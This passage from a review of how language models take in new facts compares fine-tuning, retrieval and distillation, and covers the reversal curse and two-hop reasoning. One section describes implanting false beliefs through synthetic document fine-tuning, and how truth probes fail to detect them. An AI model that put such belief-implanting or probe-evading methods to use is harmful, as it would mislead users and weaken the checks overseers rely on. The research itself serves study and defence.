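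Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added training on questions to the comparison. They made more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about 2024 events in the US. Llama 2's accuracy was 0.278 before updating, 0.329 after training on the raw text, 0.672 with RAG and 0.832 after training on questions. The raw-text result agrees with Ovadia and colleagues, but the last figure, taken at face value, would mean that changing the weights works better than retrieval.

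DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. The model may therefore have learned the facts it needed through DeepSeek-R1's wording, much as it would from paraphrases. But it also had a lot of practice with multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues added a classification head, a layer that chooses among the four options, to the question-trained model and trained it to choose correctly. With the other methods, the model had to predict the letter of the right option as the next word, and the RAG prompt contained only three worked examples.

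Familiarity with the format clearly affects these scores. A version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions reached 0.753 with RAG, eight points more than the base model, although neither was trained on the events. Training on questions also raised the base model's accuracy on physics questions in an older science test from 0.383 to 0.812. The facts in that test weren't new, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers may have been in the models' earlier training data. The options may also contain clues if language models write correct and incorrect ones in recognisably different ways.

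A better test would train a model on questions about one set of events and evaluate it on questions about another. If accuracy rose nearly as much, most of the improvement would come from practice with the format. Without that control, the 0.832 score shows that training on questions helps with this kind of exam, but not how much the model learned about 2024.

### New facts and false answers

The fine-tuning experiments of Kaplan and colleagues followed the design of an earlier study. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer in many attempts with ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on separate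 test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and $U$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Once the model has learned every example, the formula predicts 44.2% if all of them are known and 28.6% if all are unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of the damage by stopping training early. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions in the best-known category when training stopped at its best point, compared with 55.8% after full training. But the model had learned few of the new facts when training stopped early. Early stopping is therefore a good precaution when new facts end up in training data by accident, but it is of little use for teaching a model new facts.

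Kaplan and colleagues' penalty on drift largely solved this problem in their experiments, which also confirmed its cause. A model trained only on facts it already knew correctly answered 95.8% of other questions it had known the answers to, compared with 78% when unknown facts were mixed in. The penalty also worked on ordinary instruction-following data, where it reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add a few known facts late in training.

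Training on a broad sample of recent web pages seems to do less harm. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then asked them questions about the news. Five models improved on events after the cutoff, and five improved on earlier events. Across all six, the average gain was 0.043 on later events and 0.027 on earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new, so much of the training probably repeated old material, which is known to help prevent forgetting.

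These averages don't show losses on individual questions. OLMo2-7B, which improved the most, gained correct answers to 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events but lost correct answers to 9.3%. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing.

It is also unclear how many new facts the models learned. To check whether memorised pages explained the gains, Öncel and colleagues tested the models on articles published after the last training data, and the average gain was still 0.028. The training data can't have included reports of those events, so much of the improvement on recent news may come from better guesses about the present-day world. This is useful, but it doesn't give a model specific new facts, such as who became prime minister last week.

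### Search in recent models

Stronger models with web search still make many mistakes about changing facts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on difficult questions from three existing collections. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

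To find out why the two best models failed, the researchers gave each model only the documents that contained the answer, and then the same documents together with the other search results. If the model succeeded the first time and failed the second, the other results had misled it. This happened more often than a failure to find the right page. Preferring the newest page doesn't fully solve this, because a recent page may answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the whole world.

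The same work shows that tests with real facts quickly go out of date. Of the errors that Hu, Singh and colleagues found in the reference answers and their marking, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed after the reference answer was written.

### How assistants obtain current facts

Published documents for assistants of late 2026 describe using both approaches together. Developers update the weights by releasing new models with later cutoffs, and between releases the assistant gets newer facts through its prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists web search and deep research as features that users can turn on and off. GPT-6 Astra also has web search.

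Developers put some new facts directly into the system prompt. Besides the notice about export controls, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, names the company's newest models and uses text to correct a fact that the model may have learned in training. It instructs the model to refer people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because another organisation, NEDA, has permanently closed its helpline.

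The prompt also specifies when the model should not rely on its own knowledge. For news about the export controls, the model should search for later developments if it can and otherwise suggest that the user check Anthropic's website. If a parent asks about the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, the model should look up the product's label or, without web search, give no figure from memory.

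Facts about individual users are also kept in an external store. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since August everything Claude remembers about a user has appeared in a list where the user can edit or delete each item. Such control would be very hard to offer if the facts were in the weights.

Readers can't fully tell from the published prompts how the assistant decides when to search. Willison asked Claude about a part of its prompt missing from Anthropic's page, and it replied that the rules for web search and citations are in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong, but if this one is right, the decision about whether to look up current facts depends partly on unpublished instructions.

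## Controlled experiments with invented facts

A model with an external store has to find the right fact and then use it, and tests with real news rarely show which step failed. They also don't show whether the model already knew the answer. Some researchers therefore invent facts that can't have been in any training data and give them to the same model in its prompt in one run and by fine-tuning in another. The model then answers questions whose answers follow from the facts but don't appear in them. Because the prompt contains every fact the model needs, retrieval can't fail, and the comparison isolates how well the model uses facts in its prompt compared with facts learned by fine-tuning.

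### The reversal curse

The simplest inference to test is a reversal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on sentences about imaginary celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. One sentence put the description before the name, identifying the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. The model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

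Facts that the training text stated name first showed the same pattern. The model scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help. GPT-4, by contrast, could easily reverse a fact given in its prompt.

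GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people it had learned about in training. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. A model fine-tuned only on "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham" may therefore be unable to answer a question about which office Andy Burnham holds.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

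The most systematic comparison comes from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and four sets of invented facts:

- The celebrity descriptions from Berglund and colleagues.
- A hundred comparisons between made-up things. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
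- 69 syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp.
- A hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. Its structure comes from the real world, but the words are nonsense, so that dogs are "gruds" and mammals are "abmes".

For the prompt version, the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt. For the largest sets, they included only an eighth of the documents because the model handled very long prompts poorly. They scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it.

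On the celebrity reversals, Gemini scored near the ceiling with the facts in its prompt and near zero after plain fine-tuning. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names it had been trained to produce, and the correct names had appeared only at the start of training sentences. Part of the gap therefore reflects this bias, but even a score of 25% would have been far below the prompt score.

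The gap was smaller on the made-up comparisons, possibly because nonsense words made the long prompt harder to use. Scores with the prompt also fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word patterns are enough to solve some of them, but the prompt did much better.

On the hierarchy, putting the facts in the prompt worked only moderately better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right here, probably because other facts supported the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" can also connect eagles with birds through "eagles have wings." Another test used categories for which the training text gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else from that. This test was hard with either method, and having the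 facts in the prompt barely helped.

The advantage of putting facts in the prompt also depends on the model. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some of the hierarchy tests, including the syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on those facts.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap with more natural material. They wrote 75 plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

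### Training on the model's own inferences

Since Gemini could draw conclusions from facts in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write such conclusions down and added them to the training data:

1. For each sentence, the model writes rewordings and reversals.
2. For each document, the model reads it together with the whole training set and writes out every consequence it can find.
3. The researchers fine-tune on the original text and the additions, usually splitting longer documents into single sentences.

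With this change, the fine-tuned model did as well on the celebrity reversals as the original model with the facts in its prompt, and it did better on the made-up comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. Fine-tuning can therefore support these inferences if the training text spells them out. Later methods for moving facts into weights also rely on training text that the model generates itself.

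Splitting documents helps because a model learns little from a sentence it can already predict. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict. Park and colleagues trained models on questions and answers that the models had written about the news. This worked well, and in mathematics and coding it brought larger models close to their scores with the news in the prompt. But when each training example began with the news item itself, an extreme case of this repetition, the model learned almost nothing from the answers.

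The added inferences may not have improved the model's reasoning. The instructions for rewording a sentence included examples of reversals, so the additions probably contained many of the tested statements. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) examined whether the benefit carried over to other facts by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate hierarchies and adding inferences for only one. On the hierarchy without added inferences, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. The gains applied only to facts whose consequences someone had worked out in advance, as in K-Edit.

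Changing the training task has a similar limitation. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored near 0% on reversals after ordinary training. Training the model to restore hidden parts of each sentence raised its accuracy on the celebrity reversals to 45.0%, but accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely connected than two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the two directions separately, much as ROME needs a separate edit for each.

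### Joining two separately learned facts

Answering a reversed question takes one fact, but answering the question about the prime minister's university takes two. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts never appeared in the same training document. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

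There were 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn how such questions work. On the other 243, all four models recalled the individual facts but scored at chance when they had to answer the two-hop question immediately. The researchers could measure probabilities for two of the models, and both assigned the right answers about the same probability as randomly chosen ones.

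One possible explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order, since it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the first 12 or so of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. The models did answer some two-hop questions correctly when both facts appeared in one training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs.

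Llama could also combine a new fact with an old one. In this test, an invented person had a real favourite programming language, and the questions were about who created that language or when it came out. Llama answered about 20% of them correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the language. This is closer to real updating, as in the Burnham example, where only one of the two facts is new. Tests in which both facts are invented therefore exaggerate the problem, although 20% is still low.

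Old facts may be easier to combine because the original training text often combines them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models reached 97% on single facts and about 1% on two-hop questions. The researchers then added statements that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. The models had apparently not learned a general method of combining facts. The largest model had 774 million parameters, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

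### Why a fine-tuned fact is hard to build on

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced the failure to where in the model the new fact appears. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then asked who her country's head of state is. To look up the head of state, the model must represent "her country" as Japan by the middle layers. But fine-tuning mostly teaches it to output the word "Japan" near the last layer. In the middle layers, the representation of "her country" still resembles that of her old country.

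Shi tested this explanation by replacing only the internal state at that phrase with the state the original model has when it reads the new country's name. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. The second lookup was therefore still working, but fine-tuning had given it the wrong input.

His remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

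$$\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $e$ is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". The term is zero when the two match. A second term keeps the model's state unchanged when the phrase names other people. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

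The table gives percent accuracy, without written reasoning, on 213 MQuAKE questions that require combining an edited fact with an old one. The first column of scores shows how often the unedited model could combine the original facts.

| Model | Original facts | Plain fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 63 |
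| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 38 | 78 |

Doubling the model's size helped plain fine-tuning only a little. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models could recall new facts after a few passes over the data, but accuracy on chained questions rose much later and never exceeded 61%. Larger models still had this gap. On the test with invented people and real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%.

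AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early layers, scored 46% to 53% on the MQuAKE questions, also well above plain fine-tuning. But it scored only 2% to 12% when a question described the subject of the edit without naming it. These results suggest that the low scores of weight changes come more from how particular methods write the fact than from a fixed limit.

### When the model can reason in writing

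All these two-hop scores come from models that had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues' four models did well on the same questions when they could write down the intermediate answer first, which also helps on MQuAKE. Many current models reason in writing by default, so scores for immediate answers understate how well these models can use a fact in their weights.

Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on an invented hierarchy, then trained it to write down relevant facts before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On syllogisms, it scored nearly as high as a model with the entire dataset in its prompt. Unlike the added inferences, this skill carried over to a second hierarchy on which the model had not practised reasoning.

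Reversals remained difficult when no other facts could lead to the answer. To name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed invented celebrities one by one, recalled each one's description and checked it against the question. This turns a reversal into a series of forward lookups, but it works only if the model happens to produce the right name and recalls the description correctly. The model was more accurate than one trained with plain fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but much less accurate than a model with the facts in its prompt.

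Larger models have become better at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps, at least when they learned the facts in their original training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The two newer models did best when the prompt also contained a count from 1 to 300, which gave them more text to process before answering. None of the models were fine-tuned for this test, so the scores don't show how well such models would use newly trained facts. The most capable models in the fine-tuning experiments were ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

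### What perfect retrieval leaves out

The prompts in these experiments always contain the right facts, which a real retriever can't guarantee. Let $r$ be the chance that a retriever finds every fact a question needs, $u$ the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $w$ the chance that a fine-tuned model answers correctly without retrieval. If the retrieval system fails whenever a fact is missing, it does better than the fine-tuned model only when

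$$r \times u > w, \qquad \text{that is, when } r > \frac{w}{u}$$

Suppose $u$ is 0.9. If $w$ is 0.3, about what plain fine-tuning achieved in Shi's tests, the retriever has to succeed on a third of questions to match it. If better training or written reasoning raises $w$ to 0.7, the retriever has to succeed on 78%. Thede and colleagues' RAG system, which searched only once, achieved 10% on multi-hop questions.

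Lampinen and colleagues' prompts also contain every fact that the inference needs. A store of updates would normally supply only the new fact, and GPT-4 often failed in Peng and colleagues' tests when a question also required background knowledge. The near-perfect scores on invented celebrities are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will combine a retrieved fact with what it already knows.

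## Tests of whether a model treats the new fact as true

Real updates often contradict what a model has already learned, unlike the invented celebrities and animals used to compare prompts with fine-tuning. For example, a model given the name of a new prime minister may have been trained on two years of text naming Keir Starmer, and a user may insist that he still holds the office. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model keeps using a new fact under this kind of pressure. They use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

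### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible to absurd.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
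| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days |

For each fact, they wrote an account several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true. They then tried three ways of giving the fact to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
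- **AlphaEdit.** They split the account into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model's weights.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. The researchers trained a LoRA module on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

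Document training takes far more work than adding a line to a retrieval store. Teaching the model one fact took about 20 million tokens of text, which cost about $80 to generate. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original account, the model answered direct questions about as well but was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere.

### Using the fact

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would apply a fact without a reminder by giving it related tasks. For the cake fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

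Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts, though they worked less well for egregious ones. One false fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the prompted model and the document-trained model both cited the invented research, but the model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention it. AlphaEdit did poorly in all these tests, but it was designed for short facts with a clear subject and object, and these facts were hard to break down that way.

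The events after the cutoff most resemble real updates, but they are the least useful for comparing methods. The false versions were often less surprising than what happened, so even the unedited model tended to favour them when it answered. The unedited model declined to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, compared with 20% for the document-trained model.

### Defending the fact

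The methods differed much more when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Document-trained models usually kept the fact, while prompted models often gave it up. After the warning about false training, the document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. In the debate, the document-trained model defended the result with details about rural turnout. The prompted model eventually apologised and conceded that its account was problematic.

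Document training worked less well on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Document training worked better when the original model had assigned a higher probability to the false answer, and this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports similarly mixed results and recommends checking each implanted fact carefully.

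Training on documents implanted the false facts at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Training GPT-4.1 on conversations instead of documents also implanted them firmly. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may be better at detecting contradictions.

### Looking inside the model

A model could defend a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at the end of a statement, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

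$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probe separates ordinary true statements from false ones. The researchers then applied the probe to the implanted facts and counted a success only if it classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

Both prompting and document training did well on this test, except with the most egregious facts. This result doesn't support the claim in Slocum and colleagues' introduction that a prompted model internally "knows" the statements are false. Their evidence for that comes from a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They added implanted facts to the probe's training data, trained it to find any direction that separated false facts from true ones, and tested it on a held-out fact. This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but with document training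 it missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

A probe's ability to detect a new fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on traces of this wording.

### What the prompting results mean for retrieval

These results partly support the common view, because facts in the weights withstood challenges better than facts in the prompt. But AlphaEdit also writes to the weights, and its edits did not last. The advantage came from training on thousands of consistent documents, so it doesn't extend to every parameter-based method.

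The tests are also limited evidence about retrieval, because the prompts asserted falsehoods, so a model that dropped them under scrutiny was correcting a mistake. A retrieved document may be true, and it comes with a source that the model can cite or check again. A model that has just read the government's page about Andy Burnham has a better reason to reject a user's objection than one whose system prompt only asserts that he is prime minister. However, Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether a citation helps a model keep asserting a fact when challenged.

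One comparison varied how the evidence was presented. System prompts changed the model's answers least, and fictional web-search results changed them most. When a search returned the false account, even the unedited model often accepted it. The main experiments used system prompts, so they tested the weakest of these forms of evidence. The comparison used open-ended questions and didn't include a debate, so it doesn't show whether the model would still accept facts from a search after one.

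### When retrieved text contradicts memory

*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given. The researcher asks a question without any extra text to get the model's own answer, then asks again with text that contradicts that answer. The second answer can match the first, the text or neither.

Ren and colleagues' experiments with false facts about popular Wikipedia subjects allow a similar comparison. Before editing, the models gave the new answer less than 1% of the time. With SCR, the retrieval method, this rose to 77% for Llama 2, 85% for Mistral and 88% for Llama 3.1. The reasoning model gave the new answer 84% of the time with SCR, compared with 33% after AlphaEdit. Some of SCR's failures may have come from retrieving the wrong fact, so the models may have given the new answer even more often when SCR retrieved the right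 one.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report a much lower figure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put false facts in a labelled field of the system prompt and asked Qwen3-8B about them. The model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Some of the facts were as implausible as light travelling more slowly than sound. The field also didn't tell the model to answer from the fact, whereas prompts in retrieval systems commonly do.

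Plausibility also affected results in *Task Matters* (2025), where models relied more on their own knowledge when the text was less plausible. Models did worse whenever the right answer contradicted what they knew, except in tasks that required no knowledge. Conflicting text also caused mistakes when models should have ignored it. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), earlier research found that whether a model relies on the text or its own knowledge also depends on how prominent the subject is in the training data and how the text expresses its claim.

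Researchers have looked for parts of the model that control whether it answers from the prompt or from its memory. Some units of the attention layers, called heads, seem to favour the prompt, and others the memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably make a model use its retrieved text.

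Training can make a model more likely to treat facts in its prompt as true. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in the labelled field. They then asked the model simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data. The share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also became less prominent in the model's internal states. When users pushed back, the model held to the facts more firmly than it had before training, but less firmly than models trained on documents about each particular fact.

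This suggests that a model's weak commitment to facts in its prompt depends partly on its training. But Sutradhar and Roger designed the method for safety research, and their measure counts naming the source as a failure. In a retrieval system, naming the source is useful because it lets the user check the answer.

### Reasoning away an edit

A reasoning model can reject an edit without being challenged. Ren and colleagues edited a model to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model began with "Hornax", but then reasoned that this must be the star's name and answered "Hercules", the correct constellation.

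In other failed edits, like the one about the father of Eteocles, the model didn't return to the old fact. After an edit that made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of Atreus, a king in Greek myth, the model began its answer with "Darius III" but concluded that no record supported the marriage. Ren and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

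Document training held up much better when the model reasoned. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. More reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false facts, and the model switched between the false and true facts partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F, but it still chose the implanted temperature of 450°F.

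The two experiments used different models and facts, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. But 40,000 documents supply background and reasons that support the new fact. After a one-line edit, almost everything else the model has learned still supports the old answer.

### The cost of a firmly held fact

Holding a fact firmly makes a model more dependable while the fact is true. A model trained thoroughly on Burnham's appointment should keep naming him when a user insists that Starmer is still in office. But once Burnham leaves office, the same model may defend the outdated answer and invent reasons for it. If the fact is kept in an external store instead, someone can delete the old entry.

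Training a model to hold a new fact firmly can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger's document-trained comparison models scored about as well as the original model on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but were much worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up an implanted topic somewhat more often than the original model did, even after training that included ordinary web pages.

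Retrieval can correct some facts when argument fails. When a web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models became much less likely to give the implanted answer. A search could therefore correct a model that would otherwise name a former prime minister as the current one. However, false search results also changed the unedited model's answers, so a misleading page could override a correct fact.

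Warnings in the training data do little to stop a model from learning plausible false facts. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every synthetic document saying that the document was false. The model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted the plausible facts almost as well as it did without the notices. The notices weakened the effect only for egregious facts. A developer who trains a model on old news articles therefore can't assume that a correction at the top of an article will stop the model from learning the error below it.

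## Methods that transfer facts from memory into weights

Models usually reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts learned by plain fine-tuning, but a prompt lasts for only one conversation. Some methods therefore give the model a new fact in its prompt, then train its weights until it answers the same way without the fact in the prompt.

### Context distillation

Context distillation uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher answers a question with a document in its prompt. The student answers the same question without the document, and training adjusts the student's weights until its answers match the teacher's. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) gives an early general account of the method. In one of its examples, the teacher reasons step by step and the student learns to give the final answer directly.

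Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss as an average over many questions $x$ about a document $d$. With $p_\theta$ for the original model and $p_{\theta'}$ for the student, it is

$$L(\theta') = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, d)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the document is the government's page about Andy Burnham and the question is "Who is the UK prime minister?" The teacher gives Burnham a probability of 0.95, Starmer 0.04 and everyone else 0.01. The student, which hasn't seen the page, gives them 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The loss for this question is

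$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.02} + 0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.95} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.03} \approx 3.5$$

Training lowers the loss by moving probability from Starmer to Burnham. If the question is "Who was prime minister in 2020?", both copies should answer "Boris Johnson", so the loss starts near zero and rises only if the update changes that answer. Such questions therefore protect old knowledge, much as the locality term does in MEND.

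Training the student on the teacher's answers might integrate a fact better than ordinary fine-tuning does. For the university question, the teacher can combine the page with what it already knows about Burnham and answer "Cambridge", so the student trains directly on a consequence of the fact. Adding a model's own inferences to the training text has a similar effect.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Retrieved text about recent years made Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o much worse at questions about earlier years. A teacher with the same weakness might answer "Burnham" for 2020, and the student would learn this error permanently.

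*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first paper to apply the method to knowledge updates. For each new entity, a language model generated five continuations of a one-sentence definition, all mentioning the entity. The student then learned to match the teacher's predictions, but only for the words after the entity's name. The text before the name contains no sign that the definition is relevant, so training on it could change the student's predictions for all kinds of text.

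In one test, the definition describes *Dracula* as a horror series, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared" instead of "athletic". The table gives percentage accuracy for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Method | Questions about the new entity | Questions about other entities |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 18.3 |
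| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5 | 28.8 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 34.4 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-Neo | 61.8 | 32.6 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9 | 32.5 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 34.1 |

Distillation taught GPT-Neo about as much as the best fine-tuning and did less damage. It also beat putting the definition in the prompt, possibly because GPT-3.5 had added information of its own. The result was less clear on GPT-2 XL, where performance on other entities worsened by 4.2 points after distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations but did not worsen after fine-tuning on the same text. Overall, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues still found that putting the definition in the prompt worked consistently better. They could add 150 entities with little damage, but they trained on all of them together, not one after another.

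### Self-distillation fine-tuning

In the methods above, the student learns from text that another copy or another model wrote. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have the student write the text itself. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), repeats three steps:

1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, which has an example answer or a source text in its prompt, reads the student's answer and gives its own probability for every possible token at each point.
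3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes a version with a frozen teacher.

Unlike reinforcement learning, SDFT can teach a model an answer it never gives on its own. The teacher can raise the probability of "Andy" even when the student wrote "Keir".

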